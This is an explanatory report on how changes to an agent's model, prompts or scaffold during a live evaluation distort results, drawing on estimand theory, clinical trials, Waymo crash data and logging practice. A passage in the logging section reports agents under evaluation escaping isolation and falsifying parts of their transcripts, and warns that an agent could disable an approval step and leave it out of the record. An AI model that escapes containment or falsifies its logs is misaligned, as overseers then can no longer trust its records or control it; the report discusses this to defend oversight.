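# Keeping agent evaluations valid when prompts, scaffolds and model versions change mid-run

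## What a live agent evaluation measures, and how a change during the run spoils it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's booking system. A language model by itself answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. The software that turns the model into an agent is called the scaffold, though many writers say "harness". It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves: the model and its settings, the prompts, the scaffold, the tools, the permissions and the stored memory. Each exact configuration is a version, so any change makes a new one.

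Most published scores for agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed grading that a tester can rerun at will. A live evaluation instead measures an agent while it does real work for users. A company might let an agent handle refund requests for eight weeks and count how many it settles correctly. A run lasts from the first counted task to the last.

Live evaluation is slower and messier than benchmarking, but it is useful because it covers what benchmarks leave out. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model, S is the scaffold with its prompt, memory and tools, and C is the context, meaning who the users are, what they ask for and who oversees the work. They imagine the same model in two clinical systems. One passes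 a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, but testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. A live evaluation captures S and C along with M, but all three can change over eight weeks.

### What can change during a run

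| Part | Example of a change | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An upgrade, or an update that the provider does not announce | Developer or provider |
| Prompt | A new line telling the agent to confirm the order number first | Developer |
| Tools | A second search tool, or a new format in the old one's results | Developer or tool supplier |
| Permissions | A refund limit of $200 in place of $50 | Organisation using the agent |
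| Memory | Notes that the agent writes after one task and reads before the next | The agent's own activity |
| Raters | A different person, or a newer model, scoring the work | Evaluator |
| Users | New customers, or old ones who now know what the agent handles well | Often nobody in particular |
| Task mix | More disputed bills and fewer password resets | Users, season, routing rules |

A change in an agent's model, prompt, tools, permissions or memory produces a new version of the agent. The score can move even when the agent stays the same, if the raters, users or mix of tasks change.

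A change of raters is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" under the test as written, because it found a loophole in the policy that served the user better. A strict rater would mark that as a failure and a lenient one as a success. If a lenient rater replaces a strict one in week five, the success rate goes up even though the agent has not improved.

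### How much such changes matter

The scaffold can greatly change an agent's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, which it reached with an adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

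Comparisons between model versions can have the same problem. The same list of results shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the July setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The September figure needed the adapter, so part of the apparent improvement in the model comes from a change of scaffold.

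The effect of changing one part of a configuration also depends on the other parts. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the adapter. Vishwarupe and colleagues found a similar interaction in 180 transcripts from three models and four scaffolds. One scaffold, a prompt instructing the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another model. An evaluator who has measured the effect of a prompt edit on the old model therefore cannot assume it will have the same effect on the new one.

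Adding to a scaffold can lower an agent's performance even when nothing is removed. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed, added tools, skills (written procedures that the agent can look up) and specialist agents in stages, and repeated the earlier tasks at each stage. Performance on those tasks fell, although everything they required was still available. The largest relative losses in the paper's summary were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. In one set of tasks where the researchers examined the failures, the lead agent had mostly stopped calling specialists that it had used successfully before.

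The size of these losses is less certain than their existence. The 34.7% comes from a set of 63 tasks on which the agent's pass rate was about 5%, so a few tasks could account for much of it. The paper's opening figure also gives larger drops (12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%). The average can also rise. On 454 workplace tasks, the agent passed 26.0% when it saw only the tools each task required and 30.2% when it saw the whole catalogue, although its performance on earlier tasks declined as the catalogue grew. A method that stores experience from past tasks raised that 30.2% to 38.6% with the same model and tools, but gave no gain on the 63-task set.

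### The statistical ideas involved

Evaluators use a few statistical terms when judging whether a change had an effect or the results differed by chance. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, for example that the new version succeeds exactly as often as the old one. A Type I error is declaring an effect when there is none. Evaluators decide beforehand what rate of this error to tolerate, commonly 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated runs, usually 95%. An agent that succeeds on 740 of 1,000 tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 77%, provided that the same agent attempted all 1,000 tasks under the same conditions.

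Some agents make statistical decisions themselves, so changing the model can directly raise their error rate. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent that designs and runs tests of a scientific hypothesis, then decides whether to declare it validated. They set a target of 10% for Type I errors. To measure the actual rate, they shuffled the columns of the data so that hypotheses about genes no longer held, and counted how many the agent validated anyway. The agent wrongly validated 8.2% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its model and 78.0% with the less capable Claude Haiku 3.5. On a second collection of hypotheses, from fields such as sociology and economics, the same change raised the rate from 10.3% to 23.0%.

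*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites the jump from 8.2% to 78.0% as evidence that a single update can substantially change an agent's error rate. The swap from Sonnet to Haiku was dangerous in practice because a team that counted only confirmed discoveries would have seen it as an improvement. With Haiku the agent validated 83.5% of the true gene hypotheses, against 58.0% with Sonnet, because it accepted most of what it saw. A scaffold change can also do damage without a new model. When Huang and colleagues kept Sonnet but removed the scaffold's check that each test bears on the hypothesis, the error rate rose from 8.2% to 34.0%.

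Huang and colleagues tested the two models separately. If one run had switched from Sonnet to Haiku halfway through, its error rate would have been about 43%, which matches neither model's rate.

### A better agent that looks worse

Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 tasks in October as version 1 and another 1,000 in November as version 2. The numbers are invented.

| | Easy tasks | Success on easy | Hard tasks | Success on hard | Overall success |
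|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 600 | 90% | 400 | 50% | 74.0% |
| Version 2 | 200 | 93% | 800 | 55% | 62.6% |

Version 2 is better at easy tasks and better at hard tasks, and its overall score is 11.4 points lower. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. It arises because an overall score is an average weighted by the task mix:

Version 1: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74.0%

Version 2: 0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 55% = 62.6%

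Calculating what version 1 would have scored on November's tasks separates the two influences: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58.0%. The harder mix therefore lowered the score by 16 points, and version 2 raised it by 4.6. This only works if someone sorted the tasks into easy and hard without looking at whether the agent succeeded.

Confidence intervals do not prevent this mistake. If the percentages in the table are observed rates, the 95% interval for the overall difference runs from about −15.4 to −7.4 points, well below zero. The intervals for the difference on easy tasks (−1.3 to 7.3 points) and hard tasks (−1.0 to 11.0 points) both include zero. The overall difference is misleading even though it looks the most statistically secure, and adding more tasks in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around it.

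The mix might have shifted for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a billing error that caused many disputes. The upgrade might also have caused the shift, if users who found version 2 reliable began giving it harder work. In either case, a company that looked only at the overall scores would go back to the worse version.

### Four faults to keep apart

Evaluators can go wrong in four distinct ways when an agent or its surroundings change, and the repairs differ.

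A change during the run can make the result an average over different agents. Pooling October and November gives 1,366 successes in 2,000 tasks, or 68.3%. Neither version scored that in its own month, so the figure doesn't describe either version a company might deploy next. It does accurately describe the service customers received over the two months, so an evaluator has to decide what the result should describe before collecting it.

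A before-and-after difference is weak evidence about an upgrade, even when the evaluator logs the exact time of the upgrade, because other things change over the same period. If version 2 starts running in November, it gets different users and tasks from version 1, and perhaps a new rater. Adjusting for task difficulty removes one of these influences but leaves any that nobody recorded. A stronger design runs both versions over the same period and assigns tasks between them at random.

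The third fault is to change the agent because of interim results and then count later results as evidence that the change worked. For example, an agent might have a true success rate of 70% and handle 100 tasks a week, and its team might rewrite the prompt after any week below 65%. Chance alone produces such a week about one time in nine, with an average score of about 62%. If the rewrite has no effect, the following week will still average 70%, so the rewrite will appear to have added about eight points.

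This kind of selection can also make the agent itself worse when repeated over many rounds. Sun and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to improve two data-analysis agents over ten rounds, one judging whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a product feature. In each round the model read a performance report and proposed one update. Without their proposed validation procedure, the Type I error rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the launch agent, against a target of 5%. With the procedure, both rates stayed at or below 4.5%.

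Finally, repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent weekly tests at the 5% level give about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if nothing has changed. In practice, one fault leads to another. For example, a false alarm in week six leads the evaluator to change the prompt in week seven, the score drifts back to normal, and the final report averages all the weeks together.

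### Why clinical trials got there first

Medical researchers faced these problems long before anyone evaluated an agent. A clinical trial may enrol patients over years, so results accumulate while it is still running, and doctors cannot ethically ignore early signs that a treatment is harming people or plainly works. Patients who join late may differ from those who joined early, and sponsors find that their plans need revising. Regulators have strong reasons to limit Type I errors, which can put useless drugs on the market. Trial statisticians therefore developed rules for amending a protocol (the written plan fixed before the start), adaptive designs that permit modifications specified in advance, and methods for looking at the data early without raising the Type I error rate.

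Much of this carries over to agents, with the large exception that the agent itself changes during the evaluation, while a drug's formula seldom changes during a trial. When a trial adapts, it usually changes the dose, the number of patients or who may join, and keeps the compound the same. Sun and colleagues note that developers edit an agent's prompts, add skills, redesign workflows and upgrade models. Some agents also revise themselves. A drug company that switched compounds would begin a new trial, but an evaluator who began again at every prompt edit might never finish a run. The parts of trial practice that assume a constant treatment therefore need reworking before they can be used for agents.

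Agent evaluators can often keep the old version and run both versions on copies of the same task, as long as the provider still serves the old model and the task does nothing irreversible. This is an advantage over drug trials, where a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it.

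## Choosing what the result should describe

Whether a change ruins a run depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the agent in the invented example above, which moved from version 1 to version 2 between October and November, was handling refund requests. If the company wanted to know how good version 1 is, it can use only the half of the data collected before the upgrade. If it wanted to know what service its customers received, it can use all the data, because the upgrade was part of that service.

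In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that researchers set out to estimate. Four estimands cover most of what people want from a live agent evaluation. The example sentences below use the refund agent's figures, except the last, which assumes a different run.

| Estimand | Who needs it | Changes it tolerates | Sentence the final report may state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen version | A buyer, auditor or regulator approving that exact configuration | None to the agent | "Version 1 settled 74.0% of October's requests correctly." |
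| The service as its operators maintain it | Customers, managers, anyone signing a long contract | Any update that goes through the ordinary release process | "In October and November the service, updates included, settled 68.3% of requests correctly." |
| The effect of a particular change | The developer deciding whether to keep or undo it | Other changes, if they reach the old and new versions alike | "On November's mix of requests, the upgrade added 4.6 points." |
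| A design principle | Researchers, and developers of other agents | Changes of detail that leave the principle intact | "Checking the written policy before deciding raised the success rate with each of three models." |

A mid-run swap leaves an evaluation of a frozen version usable, but with fewer tasks. The 1,000 October tasks still describe version 1, with a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points instead of the ±1.9 that 2,000 tasks would have given. The report also has to state that the result applies to October, because version 1 never handled November's harder requests.

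A result that describes the maintained service stays valid through the most change, provided that engineers follow their ordinary release process during the run. If they fix every fault within hours during the run and go back to monthly updates afterwards, the result describes a level of maintenance that customers will no longer get. The two-month figure also depends on how many requests each version handled. If November had 4,000 requests and the monthly success rates were the same, the figure would be 64.9%.

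The effect of a change depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a US Food and Drug Administration paper, defines a model's "learning" as the new version's score minus the old version's score on the same current data. For the refund agent, that is the 4.6 points already calculated. On October's easier mix, version 2 would have scored 77.8% against version 1's 74.0%, a gain of 3.8 points. Both gains are correct, so evaluators have to state which mix they used. In one of the paper's simulations with X-ray images, a repeatedly updated model scored highest when the change in test data most favoured its predecessor, so much of that peak probably came from easier images.

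### What drug trials offer

The standard account of estimands is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, which publishes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies. Under E9(R1), a trial's planners specify the treatments they are comparing, the patients, the outcome they will record for each patient, and the summary measure they will use to compare the groups. A company might compare the refund agent, under its ordinary release process, with its human refund desk. The population would be all requests arriving by chat in October and November, the outcome would be a correct settlement that the customer does not reopen within 14 days, and the summary measure would be the difference in success rates.

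The planners also decide how to treat intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and change what the measurements mean or whether they exist. For example, a patient may stop the drug, add another or die. ICH distinguishes these events from missing data. In an agent evaluation, a logging fault that wipes out a week of results causes missing data. A provider replacing the model is like an intercurrent event, because the evaluator still has every result but has to decide what the results describe.

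ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and three of them apply directly to a version change:

- Under the treatment-policy strategy, researchers use every outcome whether or not the event happened. For the refund agent this gives 68.3%, the figure for the maintained service.
- Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened without the event. Version 1 would have scored about 58.0% on November's requests, which makes 66.0% over the two months.
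- Under the while-on-treatment strategy, they use outcomes only up to the event, which leaves October's 74.0%.

One run therefore has three defensible results, eight points apart, and a team that chooses among them afterwards can pick the one it likes. ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce the trial's credibility, and expects researchers to record such a change as an amendment to the protocol.

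The hypothetical strategy is the hardest to carry over from clinical trials. Patients in a trial stop or switch treatment at different times, and those who continue give some idea of how the others would have fared. Even then, ICH accepts that inference only under strong assumptions. *Is Intention to Treat Still the Gold Standard* reports that two agencies that assess medicines, NICE in England and IQWiG in Germany, appear to disagree about accepting such estimates when patients in cancer trials switch treatments. Treatment switching is the closest medical parallel to a version swap, but a swap is usually more abrupt. When a provider replaces a model, all later tasks go to the new one, so none remain on the old one for comparison.

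Where it is possible to run the old version on copies of November's tasks, the evaluator can measure its performance instead of assuming it. The evaluator still has to define "if version 1 had stayed", which could mean that nobody changed it or that the team kept patching its prompts instead of upgrading the model.

While-on-treatment results have a different problem. Agent teams often replace a version when its scores fall, so its record can understate its true success rate. Suppose the team in the earlier example, whose agent has a true success rate of 70%, replaces the version after the first week below 65% instead of rewriting the prompt. If that week is the second, the version's record will average just under 67%, although nothing was wrong with the version. ICH recommends reporting how long patients stayed on treatment alongside any while-on-treatment result. The equivalent for agents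 is reporting how long each version lasted and why the team retired it.

The treatment-policy strategy suits updates that the provider doesn't announce. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of queries about applying the guideline, reports that some practitioners think only this strategy can cover unidentified events. An evaluator who doesn't know that the model changed on 12 November cannot cut the data at that date, but can still report what the service achieved.

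Treatment-policy results can hide differences, however. ICH notes that groups in a trial may look more alike once patients leave their assigned treatments, a particular danger when the trial aims to show that one treatment is no worse than another. The same could happen if a company compares a cheap model with an expensive one, then moves both arms of the run to a third model in week five. The last four weeks would show no difference between the arms, which might make the cheap model look equivalent to the expensive one.

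The trial framework fits agents more closely when an event affects a single task. If an outage sends a half-finished refund to a back-up model, the evaluator can count the handover itself as a failure. ICH calls this a composite strategy.

### Waymo's pooled crash figures

Waymo's driverless taxis are a large example of a maintained service. In September 2026 Waymo reported on more than 270 million driverless miles, driven in five metropolitan areas through June. It said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

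The figure pools many software and hardware releases. Waymo says most of its safety research uses all driverless miles to date because dividing them reduces statistical power. It adds that road-safety researchers routinely group versions, and even manufacturers, when studying a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Recent releases count for more in the total because the fleet has grown.

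Independent researchers also reported a single rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages don't conflict because they cover different kinds of crash.

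A city deciding whether to admit the service can reasonably use the 82% figure if it expects Waymo to keep building and checking releases as it has so far. The figure is much weaker evidence about the current release. Suppose the newest release drove the last 5 million of the 270 million miles and reduced injury crashes by only 60%, while earlier releases reduced them by 82%. Its cars would have injury crashes more than twice as often as the earlier ones, but the pooled reduction would be 81.6%, which still rounds to 82%.

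Analysing that release alone wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. Over 5 million miles, the older software would therefore have about four such crashes, and the imagined release would have about eight. A conventional statistical test would miss a difference of that size about half the time.

Comparing successive totals helps a little. In June, Waymo (2026) had also reported an 82% reduction, for the 220 million miles up to the end of March. If both rounded figures are correct, the reduction over the 50 million miles in between must have been roughly 77% to 87%, assuming the human benchmark did not change. That rules out a large decline across the quarter, but a bad release that ran for one week could go unnoticed.

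Before each software release, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the particular configuration is safe enough for public roads. It doesn't rely on the pooled figure to clear new software. The crash record then helps check whether that process has been producing safe releases. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it cannot support a claim about freeway driving under any release.

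### Trials designed for moving targets

Surgeons faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had begun to repair aortic aneurysms with a tube held in place by an expandable stent. The devices were changing almost monthly, and many researchers wanted to wait until the designs settled. Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2000) argued in *Trials and fast changing technologies* for starting at once, and quoted the health economist Martin Buxton: "It's always too early to start a trial, until it is too late." By the time a technology is stable, doctors may have made up their minds and refuse to randomise patients. Keyhole removal of the gallbladder, for example, had come into general use before trials showed no benefit over an operation through a small incision.

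In the proposed "tracker trial", doctors randomise patients between the standard treatment and whichever new variants they consider reasonable alternatives. A committee revises the protocol often, adding variants as they appear and dropping those that do badly. The trial has no fixed sample size or end date, so the statistics have to allow for repeated looks at the data, as the confidence sequences described in a later section do. Researchers also combine results across devices with a "family resemblance", such as a shared material. In the paper's imagined timetable, they discover from these combined results that one material fails in several devices, and surgeons stop using it.

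The timetable is hypothetical and the paper reports no completed tracker trial, but the design suits agents well. A company could randomise tasks between the current version and a constant reference, such as its human refund desk or a frozen early version. Each version would then have its own randomised comparison with the reference. Comparisons between successive versions would remain indirect, although Lilford and colleagues expect them to be less biased when every version is compared with the same reference. They also foresaw the standard treatment becoming obsolete. With agents, the reference may disappear sooner, because a provider can withdraw an old model mid-run.

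Tracker trials mainly measure the effect of particular versions. To find out whether an idea works across versions, *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) suggests testing the idea itself. The paper deals with health apps, which developers update constantly. Before the trial starts, researchers write a principle statement that names the app's aim, the strategies it uses to change behaviour, and any technical features under test. During the trial, developers may not change anything in the statement, but they may improve the rest of the app if they document the changes.

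Mohr and colleagues give the example of MyFitnessPal, an app for losing weight and exercising more through goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback. Adding a barcode scanner would be acceptable because it only makes logging food easier. Adding social networking probably would not be acceptable, because it could motivate people by making them accountable to others, and it would then be unclear which strategy had worked. The researchers also warn that a series of small changes, each harmless alone, can add up to a different intervention, so they advise comparing each proposed version with the first as well as the latest.

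They sketch a statistical model for a sequence of such trials, which in simplified notation is:

Outcome = μ + Z × β × vₜ × u + error

μ is the average outcome in the control group. Z is 1 for people given the app and 0 for the control group, and β is the effect of an ideal version with full use. The factors vₜ and u, each between 0 and 1, describe how close version t comes to the ideal and how fully a person uses it. The difficulty is that the data determine only the product of β and vₜ. An effect of 4 points could come from an ideal effect of 5 at 80% quality or from 8 at 50%. The trials can therefore show that the principle is worth at least what its best version achieved, but estimating β itself takes a further assumption. Mohr and colleagues present the model as an illustration that would need refining.

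For an agent, the principle statement might be "The agent checks the written refund policy before it decides, so that it settles more requests correctly." A model upgrade or a reworded prompt would not change the principle, but removing the policy check entirely would end the test. The strongest evidence would come from turning off the check on a random share of tasks under each model.

The approach has two weak points when applied to agents. It works best when a principle has much the same effect regardless of the details, but Vishwarupe and colleagues found that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. A claim about a principle should therefore name the models it was tested on. Mohr and colleagues also assumed that most changes would be minor and infrequent because changing an app is expensive. Editing a prompt takes minutes, so agent teams can't rely on expense to limit changes and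 need to set a limit themselves.

### Whether to freeze the agent

The simplest way to avoid these complications is to forbid changes until the run ends. Freezing the agent makes clear which version the result describes, and other people can repeat the test for as long as they can still run that version. Medical devices that use AI have traditionally had "locked" models, and Burgon and colleagues explain that locking is meant to prevent behaviour that nobody has evaluated from emerging. Sun and colleagues found that developers who change an agent freely also risk making it worse.

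The main objection is that the result may describe a system that no longer exists. This is a serious problem in medicine, where trials can take years. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* cites a median of 7.1 years from funding to main results in publicly funded Australian trials. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* gives two to three years as the best case for a device trial.

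Freezing is easier to defend for agents than for devices because an agent run takes only weeks, but agents also change faster. Only about two months separate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in ARC Prize's results, so a newer model can arrive before even an eight-week run ends. A result for a retired version still has some use as a baseline for its successor, though it doesn't measure the successor's performance.

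Mohr and colleagues object more strongly to locking in defects. They argue that refusing to fix a fault the trial has exposed wastes the trial and may cause it to fail. They judge this risk greater and more certain than the damage careful changes might do, but give no data comparing the two. With agents, whether a fix can wait depends on how serious the fault is. An awkward phrase in the agent's replies can wait until week eight, but a fault that sends refunds to the wrong customers cannot, whichever estimand is chosen.

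Freezing an agent also provides less stability than it seems to. Burgon and colleagues point out that a locked model's performance can decay as its surroundings change. A frozen refund agent would still have lost 16 points because November's requests were harder.

Freezing makes most sense when someone has to approve an exact version and the run is short. A company that wants to keep improving its agent can instead freeze a copy, give it a random share of the tasks, and let the main service change. That share has to be large enough to detect the effect of an upgrade. At 1,000 requests a month, a 10% share gives the frozen copy 100 requests and an interval of about ±10 points, which is too wide to detect an improvement of 4.6 points. A company with that volume would have to give the frozen copy more of the real requests or run it on duplicates of them.

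## Recording the configuration and detecting unannounced changes

An evaluator needs to know which version handled each task before reporting on either version 1 or the service as its operators maintain it. This requires a record of the configuration for every task and a way to detect changes on the provider's side, which the evaluator's own record will not contain.

### What to log with each task

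In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) propose a standard record for the software around a model. An evaluator would copy or hash the whole configuration when a run starts, log every material change, and save the final state. Each entry would give the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.

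In a live evaluation the agent can change between one task and the next, so each task also needs its own entry, containing:

- the model name requested, the name the provider returned, and the date and time
- settings such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), reasoning effort, length limits and rules for retrying failed requests
- the full prompt as the scaffold sent it, after filling in its template
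- the tool definitions shown to the model
- the scaffold's commit, the identifier that version-control software gives to one exact state of the code
- the agent's permissions
- the contents of its memory before the task
- the rater, with the version of the grading instructions or scoring code

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) lists similar fields for research runs and leaves access tokens out of the record. If a provider reveals only a version string, the record includes that string and the date.

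A record for one of the refund agent's tasks might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "task": "refund-004217",
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:41:07Z",
  "model_requested": "example-model-2026-09-15",
  "model_returned": "example-model-2026-09-15",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7, "reasoning": "medium", "retries": 2},
  "prompt_template": "9c1e...",
  "prompt_sent": "51fa...",
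  "tools": "e07b...",
  "scaffold_commit": "4b7d2e9",
  "permissions": {"refund_limit_usd": 50},
  "memory_before": "77a0...",
  "rater": "08be...",
  "release_id": "c3d8...",
  "version_id": "a91f..."
}
```

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file or text. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Hashing the fields that define the configuration gives each version its own identifier. The software has to write those fields in a fixed order and format first, or identical settings could produce different hashes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does this for its experiment settings, so that they give the same hash on any machine.

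The full prompt includes the customer's request, so it differs for every task even when the agent hasn't changed. The version identifier should therefore cover the prompt template, and the evaluator should store the full prompt separately. Memory is harder to handle because an agent that takes notes after each task is strictly a new version every time. The sample uses a `version_id` that covers everything, including memory, and a `release_id` that covers everything except memory, so the evaluator can group tasks that ran on the same release.

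The scorer needs a separate hash. *Relic* (2026) computes one from the scoring code, so a changed scorer gets a new hash and old results keep the hash of the scorer that produced them.

Hashes show that two configurations differ but not how, so the evaluator also has to keep the hashed files. An automatic check for missing fields also helps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) provides a standard format and a 90-line checking program, though the program would accept implausible values such as a temperature of 999.

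The agent must not be able to edit the log. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent able to disable an approval step could also leave that change out of the record. They cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents under evaluation broke out of their isolation. The investigation found small falsified parts in about 7% of the transcripts examined, where the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The safest place to record a change is therefore the system that enforces it. For example, the payment system should log the refund limit it applied.

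### What the record cannot show

A hash covers only what the evaluator can read. With a hosted model, the evaluator cannot read the weights, any hidden instructions, the safety filters, the numerical precision or the hardware. Tools pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since a supplier can change a search engine without changing its description.

A model's name may not show which version ran. The provider may point an alias at a newer model, whereas a snapshot name should keep referring to the same model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives `gpt-4o` as an example of an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as a snapshot. Evaluators should request the snapshot wherever one exists.

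A provider can change the model behind an alias many times. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). An undated name can also refer to a fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's have since its Claude 4.6 models. Even so, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that behaviour drifted under one of those names. A provider can keep the weights fixed and still change the software or hardware that runs them.

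Abraham and Bucknall audited what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose, using public documents and ordinary access to the services. All nine providers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a snapshot that users could pin, and two listed the snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Because the audit measures disclosure, it shows that users could miss a change but not how often changes happen.

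Better identification is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old models available. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can hash the weights directly. Providers could also run models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the configuration that produced it, but this would require their cooperation and substantial engineering.

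OpenAI has offered a partial substitute, a `system_fingerprint` field that identifies the backend behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. Each name returned between 37 (for a dated snapshot) and 223 different values. No value accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name, so two random answers from the same name would have different fingerprints at least four times in five. The field changes too often to be useful as an alarm, and a new value doesn't show that behaviour changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the value means. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

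### Evidence that served models change

Concern about drift goes back to a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts this result and describes it as happening without a version change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the versions compared were explicitly different. The study is therefore evidence that successive versions can differ greatly, but it provides little evidence about whether a fixed snapshot stays fixed. The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 got worse at programming, since extra text around the code also stops it from running.

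Providers have confirmed some unplanned changes. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Anthropic has also reported faults that misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025. Such faults are hard to catch with occasional checks, because even at the 16% rate, hourly test requests would encounter one only about four times a day.

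The broadest evidence comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year across all 189. At that average rate, an endpoint would have about a one in eight chance of changing during an eight-week run. The rate varied widely by provider, from none on 19 OpenAI endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, where the chance of a change during the same run would be more than one in four. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

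These changes are only suspected because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers asked four companies about earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold for flagging a change, so the count probably leaves out small ones.

The absence of alarms at OpenAI is compatible with the constantly changing fingerprints, because OpenAI could move requests among many backends that produce nearly the same answers. The data also come from different years, with Chauvin and colleagues collecting theirs in 2025 and Ristea and Mavroudis in 2026.

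In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation for a change in experimental results. An agent chose among 11 prompt styles, GPT-4o judged the results, and the agent shifted towards the styles that won. Liu then measured how far training on one kind of task altered the preferences the agent learned on another. A score of 0 meant no effect, and Liu counted anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026 the average over eight repetitions was 1.176. In June the same protocol, under the same snapshot name, gave exactly 0 in all eight.

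The data support a weaker conclusion. The agent picks styles at random and adjusts its preferences after each comparison, so a working experiment would be very unlikely to give exactly 0 eight times in a row. A fault such as failed requests would explain the zeros more simply. Exact zeros also made up 83% of the repetitions with a judge from Alibaba and 97% with one from DeepSeek. The GPT-4o requests went through an intermediary that could have altered or redirected them. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through another service, the strong effect returned, with an average of 1.254. Liu calls a test through that service an official replication in one passage but says in another that no official replication was attempted.

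The study shows that a conclusion can reverse even when the snapshot name stays the same, but the cause could have been the model, the intermediary or the experiment's own code. Sending a fixed set of test prompts directly to OpenAI in both months and saving the raw answers could have helped distinguish these causes.

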